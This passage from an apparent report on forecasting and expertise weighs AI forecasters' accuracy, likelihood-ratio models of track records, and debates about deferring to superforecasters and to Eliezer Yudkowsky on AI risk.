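Around 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if they had partly misunderstood what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026.

Causal forecasts are harder to score, because the real world happens only once. The institute's solution is to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026), computer players play up to turn 60, and the forecaster reads a report on each civilisation's cities, money, technology and wars. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as giving a civilisation 500 more gold, and let both versions continue. Any systematic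 difference between the versions must come from that change. The paper demonstrates this with two such changes.

A larger study, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60. If a civilisation captured a city in 300 of the replays, the true probability was about 30%, and a model's forecast of 50% was off by about 20 points. Scoring forecasts against these probabilities keeps the luck of a single outcome from affecting the score.

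On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, none of the 24 models beat the base rate, which is how often the same kind of event happened in the other games. The researchers then told the models one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

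The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models because the base rate drew on other games that they never saw. The researchers also ran them mostly on their lowest reasoning settings, without the research procedures that the best AI forecasters use. The study therefore shows a weakness of language models used on their own, and better procedures may or may not fix it.

The November study tested causal questions with a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. Models predicted how many people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a method that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. But without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat a forecast calculated from standard epidemic equations.

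### Predicting real experiments

Evidence from economics is more encouraging. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of recent studies and asked them to predict results that came out after the models' training data ended. Nearly all the studies were randomised experiments, so the models were predicting causal effects. Because chance decides who gets the treatment in such an experiment, a difference between the groups reflects the treatment and not the circumstances that led people to choose it.

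The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, predicted 862 effects from 21 papers. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always guessing no effect. It was also fairly good at identifying which effects were hard to predict.

The models may have done better here than in Freeciv because they had detailed plans to read and economists have published many similar experiments. An AI treaty between great powers has far fewer precedents. Even in ordinary experiments, a model that correctly predicts an average effect may not predict who will benefit. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) compared data from human participants with answers that an older model, GPT-4o, gave in their place. It made 108 comparisons to see whether effects differed between kinds of people. The human data showed a significant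 difference in six and GPT-4o's answers in 11, but never in the same comparison. The two agreed only in the other 91, where neither showed a significant difference.

### AI forecasters on AI

AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as Todd found human forecasters have done. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's agents solved one in September, which gives a 5% forecast a Brier score of about 0.90. A single surprise could be bad luck, but Alexander says that human and AI forecasters have made the same kind of error every year. Some experts, however, doubt that AI is an unusually difficult subject to forecast.

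This may be partly because some bots' instructions stress the status quo. Language models also learn mostly from text people wrote when AI was less capable, which could lead them to underestimate the chance of rapid progress. If so, different AI forecasters would tend to make the same mistake.

Errors about AI can also spoil forecasts about other subjects. FutureSearch gave a 7% chance of halving colds by 2040, explaining that this would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose the chance is 7% without such acceleration and 40% with it. If there is an even chance that the acceleration comes in time, the forecast should be 23.5%. Most forecasts about the 2040s probably depend on AI in a similar way.

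Alexander also asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI, enforced by checks on data centres. FutureSearch's gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He admits that these forecasts were unwelcome, since his movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. He kept his view, arguing that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters had a good record.

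He may be right, but anyone could use the same argument to dismiss a forecast they dislike. It would be more convincing to decide which kinds of question to trust an AI forecaster on before seeing its answers. A low probability isn't in itself a reason to stop working on the treaty. A campaign that raised the chance from 1% to 3% might be well worth its cost, while a campaign would be wasted on a treaty that had a 60% chance with or without it.

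### Testing whether the skill transfers

Researchers can test AI forecasters far more thoroughly than people. The 2022 tournament scored only 38 questions, while the November study asked each model 3,000 yes-or-no questions about simulated cities alone. If scores on single questions typically vary by 0.3, luck typically shifts the average over 38 independent questions by about 0.3/√38 ≈ 0.05, and over 3,000 by about 0.005. The real gain is smaller because many questions were about the same 15 cities and so were not independent. Researchers can also reword a question and ask a fresh copy of the model, whereas a person would remember their first answer.

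Lee and colleagues checked whether the models that forecast best in the simulations also forecast best on three sets of real questions. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.90 for Metaculus and 0.86 for Prophet Arena, a test based on prediction markets, but only 0.37 for ForecastBench. More capable models tend to do better at everything, which could explain much of this. When the researchers adjusted for general capability, the correlations fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero, so it remains uncertain whether skill specific to forecasting carries over from the simulations to real questions.

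Models did make one specific mistake in both settings, setting their high estimates too low. The researchers asked them for a number that the outcome should exceed no more than a quarter of the time. The outcome exceeded it 56% of the time in forecasts 150 turns ahead in Freeciv, and 82% of the time in forecasts of historical American measles cases 20 weeks ahead. So a simulation can reveal a mistake that also affects forecasts about the real world.

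Repeated testing also gives developers more chances to win by luck. Paleka and colleagues described an election gamble in which the gambler does very well half the time. A developer could enter two systems, one betting on each candidate, and almost certainly own the winning system. A second contest about a different election would show whether that system had any skill.

### What the tests would leave out

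Simulations test whether a forecaster understands a world whose rules somebody has written. In strategy, people often disagree about what the rules are. If a programmer makes simulated governments slow down AI after every accident, a forecaster can learn that from the game, but not whether real governments would do the same. Lee and colleagues also warned that skill in the strategy game Freeciv might not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents.

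*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), another study based on Freeciv, concludes that more capable models make worse forecasts when accuracy matters most. Models can do well by assuming a trend will continue, but they fail if they are too confident that it will last through a war or a change of regime. More capable models generally scored better in the November study, so average scores can hide this problem.

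Forecasting tests also supply the questions. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench leaves out the work of formulating the right ones. In the epidemic simulation, for example, someone had already thought of vaccinating people and chosen to count infections.

An AI forecaster's track record also covers only the version that made the forecasts. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the new one will probably be more accurate on average, but it may have new faults on rare kinds of question. Many forecasters also run on models from companies that AI regulation would affect. A model could be slanted on AI regulation and still have an excellent record on interest rates and elections. Researchers could look for such a slant in its forecasts on AI-company questions that resolve within months, but they could not yet check its forecasts of what regulation would achieve by 2050.

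## How much should a track record change one's mind?

A good record should raise a listener's opinion of someone's strategic judgement only to the extent that good strategists are more likely than poor ones to have such a record. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely they are. Doctors use the same kind of ratio to work out how much to infer from a patient's test result.

Imagine that 2,030 people take a screening test for bowel cancer and 30 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 20 of those 30, and also for 180 of the 2,000 people without cancer. A positive result is therefore 67% likely in someone with cancer and 9% likely in someone without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. But only 20 of the 200 people with a positive result have cancer, because the disease is rare among those tested.

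Bayes' rule combines the starting probability with the evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio,

where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). A listener who thinks one speaker in five has good strategic judgement starts with odds of 0.25. Moving to one in four on learning that the speaker wrote a celebrated paper means giving the paper a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Moving to nine in ten would take a ratio of 36.

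*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* sets out a rough scale that medical researchers use for these ratios. A ratio between 1 and 2 means a minimal increase in the likelihood of disease, 2 to 5 a small increase, 5 to 10 a moderate one, and above 10 a large and often conclusive one. Nanda called research success both "weak" and "moderate" evidence, which are far apart on this scale. A ratio of 2 would raise a 10% chance to 18%, while a ratio of 7 would raise it to 44%.

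### From a record to a likelihood ratio

Nobody has measured how much more common celebrated papers or good Brier scores are among good strategists than among others. A simple model can still show what the answer depends on, though its numbers are only illustrative.

The model needs two inputs. The first is the record's reliability, R, or how far it reflects lasting skill and not luck. The second is the skill correlation, s, between the skill that the record measures and strategic judgement. The correlation between the record itself and strategic judgement is then

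r = s√R.

*Reliability and statistical power* gives the general formula, which also corrects for noise in the other measure. That correction is unnecessary in the model because a listener cares about the person's actual judgement.

Now assume that records and strategic judgement both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations from the average. About one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average. Someone whose record is x standard deviations above average will, on average, be rx above average in strategic judgement. People with identical records still differ in judgement, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The top tenth of strategists begins 1.28 standard deviations above average, so the chance of belonging to it is

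1 − Φ((1.28 − rx) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

With a skill correlation of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.5, r is about 0.21. Someone whose record is two standard deviations above average is then expected to be 0.42 standard deviations above average in strategic judgement. The chance that this person is in the top tenth for strategic judgement rises from 10% to about 19%, a likelihood ratio of (0.19/0.81) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 2.1. The table gives other cases for an equally good record.

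| Skill correlation | Reliability | Expected strategic judgement | Chance of being in the top tenth | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 19% | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 23% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 24% | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 43% | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.52 | 64% | 16 |

If the skill correlation is only 0.3, even a record that contained no luck would leave a 76% chance that the person is outside the top tenth. Scoring a forecaster on another thousand questions about elections would therefore do little to help a listener who wants advice on AI policy. Scoring the forecaster on something closer to AI policy would help more.

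A bad record is also evidence. In the 0.3 and 0.5 case, someone whose record is two standard deviations below average has about a 4% chance of being in the top tenth. Someone with no record still has a 10% chance, so the model doesn't justify treating an unknown speaker as a bad one.

A second good record is further evidence if it adds new information. For example, a researcher might also be two standard deviations above average at forecasting. If each record has a correlation of 0.21 with strategic judgement and the records have nothing else in common, the researcher's chance of being in the top tenth for strategic judgement rises to about 31%. It would rise less if both records mainly reflected general intelligence.

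Even a good strategist can be wrong about a particular claim. Suppose people in the top tenth for strategic judgement answer hard yes-or-no questions about strategy correctly 80% of the time, and everyone else 52% of the time. A listener who knows nothing about a speaker should expect the speaker to be right 55% of the time. Learning that the speaker has an excellent track record raises this to 57% with the weaker pair of inputs, and to 70% with the stronger pair.

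### Which inputs does the evidence constrain?

Tournament data give a fairly good estimate of how reliable a forecasting record is. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied 326 volunteers who answered geopolitical questions in a later IARPA tournament. They split the 188 questions into two equal halves by the order in which they resolved. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first half and in the second was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the scoring method.

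Those figures are for half a season, and longer records are more reliable. If h is the correlation between the halves, a standard formula gives the reliability of the whole season as 2h / (1 + h), which here is between 0.53 and 0.57. So 0.5 is a reasonable estimate of the reliability of a volunteer's record over one season, in which the average volunteer answered about 14 of the questions.

The Good Judgment Project produced a higher figure. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's book on superforecasters gives a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status for a second year. Some of that stability may come from the special treatment they received.

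Forecasters can also show their skill without a long tournament. Himmelstein led the development of a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, according to the abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. A Good Judgment Project participant notes, in a blog post with the same title, that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. The participant also estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from a few lucky guesses.

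All of these figures describe people who answered questions chosen by someone else. Nobody knows how reliable a commentator's record is when the commentator chose what to predict, and a figure for research records would also be a guess.

The skill correlation is more of a guess, and it affects the answer more. Researchers can't calculate it because they have no scores for strategic judgement. The nearest evidence counts against relying on research records, since academics with more citations were no better at predicting the results of experiments in their own field.

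For forecasting records, one can at least estimate how much intelligence would contribute to the correlation between forecasting skill and strategic judgement. Himmelstein and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and forecasting accuracy, or roughly 0.27 after allowing for luck in the accuracy scores. If intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with strategic judgement, and is the only thing that forecasting skill and strategic judgement share, the correlation between the two is 0.27 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14.

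Forecasting and strategy probably share more than that. The proficiency test's developers found that sensitivity to base rates and skill at revising probabilities predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence, and both should help a strategist. That makes a correlation of 0.3 plausible but does not rule out 0.1 or 0.5. A correlation of 0.8 would make forecasting and strategy almost the same skill, which is hard to believe when excellent forecasters disagree so widely about AI.

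The bell curve is also an assumption. The relationship might be stronger or weaker among the very best researchers than in the middle of the profession, and nobody has data on that.

### Comparing people who are already eminent

The likelihood ratio of 2.1 compares someone who has an excellent record with the whole population of researchers or forecasters. A listener at a conference has a different problem, because all the speakers have good records. The model gives the chance that the person with the better record is also the better strategist:

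| Records compared (standard deviations above average) | Skill correlation 0.3, reliability 0.5 | Skill correlation 0.8, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 62% | 95% |
| 2 and 1 | 56% | 80% |
| 2 and 1.8 | 51% | 57% |

When two speakers have nearly equal records, preferring the more famous one is not much better than tossing a coin, even if research and strategy are closely related skills.

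The way organisers choose speakers could even reverse the relationship between research record and strategic skill. Suppose that in some field one person in ten is outstanding at research, one in ten is outstanding at strategy, and the two skills are unrelated. The organisers invite everyone who is outstanding at either. Any speaker who is not an outstanding researcher must then be an outstanding strategist, while only one in ten of the outstanding researchers is. Among these speakers, a brilliant research record is therefore evidence against strategic skill. Real invitations don't follow such a strict rule, but inviting some people for their papers and others for their policy work pushes the relationship in this direction.

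### Experts with equal records who disagree

If two equally good experts give opposite answers, their records cancel out. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being right about whether a law would reduce the risk from AI. A yes from one has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3, and a no from the other has a ratio of 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. The product is 1, so the listener's probability stays the same. A slightly better record on one side changes little. If the chances were 70% and 65%, a listener who started at 50% would move to 56% in favour of the better expert's answer.

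Only the records cancel. The experts may have given good or bad reasons, and the listener can still weigh those.

Disagreement among many experts also limits how much weight their shared credentials deserve on the disputed question. If half of a profession answers yes and half answers no, exactly half are right, so belonging to that profession is no better a guide than a coin toss, however impressive its members are. With a 60–40 split, at most 60% can be right. The same people might still be right about nearly everything else.

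Both situations occur in the debate about AI. Superforecasters and experts scored nearly the same in the 2022 tournament. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI sooner also scored nearly the same as those who expected it later.

Some people still cited that survey's rankings as a reason to listen to the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, who came second and third. In a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organiser of the 2026 survey warned that readers might be making too much of so few questions. The organiser pays attention to Greenblatt and Cotra, but almost entirely for other reasons. Cotra says she now defers heavily to Greenblatt and similar engineers about when advanced AI will arrive, because they understand the arguments she considers most important and have much more hands-on experience with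 the newest systems. She is relying on her own assessment of what they know rather than on a ranking.

### Should anyone defer to superforecasters about AI?

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks superforecasters' opinions on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. He accepts four main reasons for deferring to someone and argues that none of them applies to superforecasters.

His first ground is a visibly good record in the subject itself, because people often have sensible views about their own specialty and wild views about everything else. He notes that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. At the time, he knew of no systematic superforecaster predictions about AI's effects outside the tests, but he doubted they would have been accurate. Todd's later review supports him, since superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue.

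Larsen would also defer to people whose profession selects strongly for correct beliefs. He would believe a mathematician's surprising claim about her own area, since other mathematicians can check proofs and tend to reward people who get them right. He thinks the selection of superforecasters is far less strict. Another forecaster in the same discussion guessed, without data, that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time.

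The third ground for trusting someone's judgement is a habit of making correct arguments. If someone keeps changing your mind with arguments you can check, it makes sense to trust their conclusions even when you can't follow every step. Larsen found the superforecasters he has met smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable about AI. Their main argument, as he heard it, was that new technologies have rarely threatened humanity with extinction. He rejects that base rate because he thinks AI is more like the arrival of a new, smarter species than an ordinary technology.

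Lastly, he would defer to someone honest and much more intelligent than him. He doesn't think superforecasters qualify, or that someone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, would.

A former Metaculus employee supported Larsen's third point, having asked many professional forecasters about AI risk and found that they were almost entirely unaware of the arguments and had little interest in them. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, most of them superforecasters, came to know the worried group's arguments well and hardly changed their estimates.

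Larsen's most thorough critic made three main replies. One was that nobody has a track record in all the relevant subjects. How AI turns out depends on regulation, how quickly businesses adopt it and what the technology can do, and a "domain expert" may just be someone with strong opinions about a complicated area. This is a good reply to anyone who would defer to AI experts instead, but it doesn't strengthen the case for superforecasters, who have no such record either.

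Another reply was that Larsen's third ground is partly circular, because he uses his own view of AI to decide that the superforecasters reason badly and then uses that verdict to dismiss their disagreement with him. Larsen agrees that he relies on his own views, but he thinks this is legitimate when judging whether someone's arguments are good.

He has a point, because a listener who never relied on their own judgement could not assess an argument. But people who use this method reach different verdicts. Two critics judged the superforecasters against answers they already had. One called their estimate of extinction from AI ludicrously low and unfit to guide decisions. The other noticed that their estimate of extinction from nuclear war was about 600,000 times his own, and concluded that their AI estimates deserved little trust.

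In the last of the three replies, the respondent granted that superforecasters had forecast AI benchmarks badly and that people like Larsen's colleagues had done better. The respondent then asked how much this should matter for their wider views, and wished that somebody would work through the maths.

The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament allow a rough estimate of how much to change one's mind. The experts gave the actual result on the MATH benchmark a probability of 21.4% and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%, so that result favoured the experts' view of AI progress by a ratio of 2.3. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65. But the questions depend on the same trend. If they have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions, and the combined ratio falls to about 5.

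Now take a listener who gave the two groups equal weight at first, and so put the risk of extinction from AI halfway between 3% and 0.38%, at about 1.7%. If the ratio of 5 carried over in full from benchmarks to extinction, the weighted average would become

(5 × 3% + 0.38%) / 6 ≈ 2.6%.

If it didn't carry over at all, the average would stay at 1.7%. Even the ratio of 65 could only raise it to 3%, because an average of two estimates can't exceed the larger one. Benchmark results alone therefore can't take this listener from the tournament's estimates to a 20% risk.

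The change is bigger when the experts' forecasts are further apart. In the 2023 project, the worried group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Applying the same ratio of 5 to those figures would move the average from about 10% to about 17%, again assuming, generously, that skill with benchmarks carries over completely.

The forecaster who guessed at the ability of AI safety staff thinks specialisation and complexity matter more to whether a question suits superforecasters than its being short-range, which is the strength people often credit them with. A foundation official deciding on a grant is predicting what the money will achieve, and would probably do so better than a superforecaster. Choosing the best chess move is clearly a job for a chess player. The forecaster couldn't say where long-range questions about AI belong on a scale from geopolitics to chess.

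Larsen also objects that deference harms the group. If everyone keeps adjusting to everyone else, fewer people have new ideas, errors spread, and beliefs become vaguer as they pass between people. He wants people to state their own view even when it is less likely to be right. His critic replied that members of a community can share mistakes without deferring to anyone, because the people around them influence which objections they look for. The critic suggested that people argue from their own view but also take other people's views into account when they act. That seems right for researchers, whose colleagues learn more from an independent opinion than from a repeated one, but originality is less useful to an official who has to decide on a law next month.

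### The case for relying on records anyway

The best argument for using track records is that the alternatives are worse. A layperson can't check a technical argument about alignment, and without track records would have to judge mostly by how confident a speaker sounds, how coherent the story is and how important the speaker's job is. Neither confidence nor coherence is a reliable sign of accuracy, and even Nanda knows of few better guides than a good record of non-trivial predictions.

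Researchers who have compared track records with other signs of skill have found that records predict accuracy better. Himmelstein and colleagues gave their volunteers intelligence tests, questionnaires on thinking style and a political quiz. Once as few as 20 questions had resolved, the volunteers' performance so far predicted their later accuracy better than all of those measures together. At first the useful part of that performance was how many forecasts a person had made. Accuracy became the best single predictor only after about 40 questions. The study covered only forecasting, so it doesn't show that a forecasting record is also the best predictor of strategic judgement.

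A likelihood ratio of 2 can also be very useful to someone who makes many choices. If a foundation picks 100 advisers at random from a profession, about ten will be in the top tenth for strategic judgement. If it picks 100 people whose records are two standard deviations above average, the model's weaker inputs give about 19. But a listener who follows just one such person has about a four in five chance of picking someone outside the top tenth, so the record gives that listener almost no reason to stop thinking.

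### Does trusting everyone less change whom to follow?

One of Nanda's readers suggested that a listener who discounts every expert equally will keep the same favourites and only become less certain. This holds in the model, as long as the discount really is equal.

Suppose a researcher's research record is 2 standard deviations above average and a forecaster's forecasting record is 1.5 above. If both kinds of record have a correlation of 0.3 with strategic judgement, the researcher's expected judgement is 0.6 standard deviations above average and the forecaster's is 0.45. Halving both correlations gives 0.3 and 0.225, so the researcher is still ahead. But if a listener lowers only the correlation for research records, to 0.2, the researcher's expected judgement falls to 0.4, below the forecaster's 0.45.

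Nanda's warning is mostly of the second kind, because it concerns research records and he still recommends looking at predictions. It could therefore change whom a listener follows. It is less clear that it should, since nobody has shown that forecasting records correlate more strongly with strategic judgement than research records do.

An equal discount can still change what a listener does. Suppose a listener gives a proposed law an even chance of making AI safer, and a trusted adviser says that it would. If the adviser's word has a likelihood ratio of 9, the listener's estimate rises to 90%, but if the ratio is 1.5, it rises only to 60%. The listener leans the same way in both cases, but if the law is costly enough to be worth passing only above 70%, the discount reverses the decision. At 60%, the listener might prefer a cheap trial that the government can easily undo.

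Some people respond to weak experts by giving more weight to their own opinion, which Larsen's critic called common and overrated. A layperson's views on AI strategy have usually been tested even less than the researcher's. In the model's weaker case, someone with an excellent record still has a 62% chance of being a better strategist than someone with an average one, so the layperson would do slightly better to trust the researcher, but should expect that choice to be wrong fairly often.

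## How should a reader judge a claim about AI risk that rests on someone's record?

A track record is only one of the things a layperson can use to judge an expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a listener who hears two experts contradict each other and must choose between them without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence the listener might have: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and the agreement of other experts.

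### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Most of an expert's argument depends on statements that a layperson can't check, but a layperson can still notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one expert has a reply to every objection and the other never has one, Goldman treats this as some evidence that the first knows more. He gives little weight to quick, fluent replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those too. Many arguments about AI risk are in plain language, so outsiders can follow them better than most technical disputes. But these arguments seldom have a clear winner, as the sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project found.

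Agreement among experts is less useful than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, even when he is wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If five researchers give the same warning independently, and each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243. If four of them would have repeated the first one's opinion whether or not it was true, the combined ratio is only 3.

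An expert who has heard a colleague's reasons still adds separate evidence by agreeing, if they looked hard for flaws and would have rejected a bad argument. AI safety is a small field, so a reader should ask how each expert reached their estimate before counting how many agree.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree vouch for its holder. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other specialists think someone understands machine learning. No university tests people on whether AI will cause human extinction, and nobody knows how to grade such an exam.

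Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He also worries about biases shared by a whole field, whose members may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders when they compete for money. Nearly everyone well informed about AI risk has something at stake. Company employees may own shares, and safety researchers depend on donors who think the danger is real. A listener learns more when someone argues against their own interest, as when an engineer calls for a pause in the work that pays her.

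Goldman thinks past records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A layperson who has watched many such predictions come true can conclude that astronomers know something, without learning any astronomy. The astronomers can then vouch for their students and colleagues.

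Some claims about AI become easy to check. For example, anyone can now find out whether AI has solved a famous mathematics problem. But a claim about extinction becomes easy to check only when it is too late to use the answer. Forecasters who have proved themselves on benchmarks can vouch for someone's benchmark forecasts, but that doesn't qualify them to vouch for the person's judgement about extinction.

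### When only experts can recognise an expert

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has studied subjects in which Goldman's eclipse test isn't available. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if laypeople have no test for expertise in it and it has no link to another subject that does have such a test. Morality and art are plausible examples. Laypeople can still find good experts in these subjects, but they risk what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, in which someone with poor judgement picks bad experts, learns from them, and becomes even worse at picking experts.

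Several parts of AI risk have public tests. Anyone can check whether a security expert broke into a system, or whether a company kept its promise to delay a release. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes uncertainty so deep that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters, so the subject as a whole has no agreed test. The hardest part to check is whether an AI far more capable than people would keep the goals its designers intended.

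Newcomers on either side of the debate can end up in a self-reinforcing echo chamber. Someone who finds catastrophe obvious may choose teachers who agree, adopt their idea of a good argument, and then find every sceptic shallow. Someone who finds the worry silly can go wrong in the same way. Newcomers can partly protect themselves by choosing some advisers for their results on the testable parts of the subject, before asking what they think about extinction.

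### An audit of Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did more than almost anyone to develop the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. In 2022 he began saying in public that it almost certainly will. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, thought that many people, especially newcomers, were adopting Yudkowsky's pessimism out of respect for him, so he examined Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

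Garfinkel counted five past claims:

| What Yudkowsky claimed | When | Garfinkel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | 1999 | Wrong |
| His small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| A small team with little computing power would write an AI that rapidly improved itself and transformed the world | 2008 | Very overconfident, and probably wrong |
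| The existing arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | Early 2010s | Overconfident |
| Theorems about rational choice give strong reasons to worry about advanced AI | Mid-2010s | Overconfident, if later critics are right |

Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk any more than they would to any other smart person who has thought about it for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

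The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to how Garfinkel had chosen the claims. Ngo argued that most people without embarrassing predictions on their record have never made a big claim, and that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He thought a better test was whether others in the field had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, as many had. Garfinkel replied that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been first because they went further than the evidence supported.

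Garfinkel is right about that distinction, and Ngo's alternative test has a weakness that Goldman would recognise. A shift towards Yudkowsky's views is good evidence if people made it because they checked his arguments, but hardly evidence at all if they made it because they admired him. Garfinkel wrote the post because he suspected that admiration played a large part.

Other readers doubted that the oldest claims were relevant. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, and one reader compared citing that work to digging up somebody's bad school essay. Garfinkel answered that few students start an organisation and spend years trying to stop a technology they expect to kill everyone within a decade. He also thought the nanotechnology prediction was unusually relevant because it was so similar to the one Yudkowsky was now making about AI.

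The two sides disagreed, too, about what to do with an original thinker who is overconfident. Ngo's answer was to correct for the overconfidence and keep listening. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind his research, and everyone else in the field gives them 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

A donor would then consider Yudkowsky's research about twice as promising as the rest of the field does, and Ngo thought a factor of two seldom decides whether to fund something.

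Another commenter pointed out that the exact probability sometimes matters far more. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic can make a difference in only one future out of 10,000, compared with one out of two if the chance is 50%. A donor choosing between the two causes would get very different answers from these estimates.

### How to audit a record fairly

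Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in the post itself. He later wrote, in his reflections on the discussion, that he had spent time a few years earlier reading old papers and mailing lists, and came away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation. For the post, he used the examples that came to mind first. He acknowledged that he should have described this process and that he had not properly defended his conclusion about deference, and he said he might drop the example about rational choice. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

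How an auditor finds a writer's failed predictions can matter more than how many there are. Suppose 90% of overconfident writers with a long career have at least five bad predictions in their archives, and 60% of well-calibrated writers do too. An auditor who searches for five failures and finds them has evidence of overconfidence with a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Suppose the auditor instead draws ten predictions at random from those the writer was 90% sure of, and five turn out wrong. If the predictions are independent, a well-calibrated writer would have exactly five failures about 0.15% of the time, and a writer whose 90% predictions come true half the time would have five about 25% of the time. The same number of failures then gives a likelihood ratio of about 165.

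A fair auditor should decide which writings to search before reading them, count successes as well as mistakes, and search a comparable person's writings in the same way. Garfinkel mentions that Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, was closer to the truth about the importance of computing power and data but praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. A reader who saw only one of the two records would misjudge how unusual its mistakes were.

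It also helps to quote the original words. In the main text, Garfinkel says Yudkowsky suggested that the economy could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In the milder quotation in Garfinkel's footnote, Yudkowsky said that this figure "doesn't sound right" except for the very last stage, after an AI had acquired nanotechnology, and that getting to the critical point would take some years. Garfinkel argues, correctly, that the prediction is extreme either way, but readers should be able to judge that for themselves. Yudkowsky didn't have time to check the post before it appeared, and Garfinkel put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%.

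Even a fair audit of someone's record goes out of date. In 2022 Garfinkel could reasonably say that recent progress counted against the 2008 picture of AI rapidly improving itself. By late 2026 METR reported that AI had probably sped up AI research at Anthropic. That still looks very different from a small team in a basement with little computing power, so Yudkowsky was wrong about how self-improvement would start. But how fast it will go from here is a more open question than it was in 2022.

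### Examining one claim step by step

A reader who meets a claim about AI risk that depends on the speaker's reputation can ask seven questions:

1. What exactly is the claim, and by when?
2. Which smaller claims does it depend on?
3. For which of these does the speaker have a record?
4. Who scored the record, and how did they choose what to count?
5. Do equally qualified people disagree?
6. What does the speaker stand to gain or lose?
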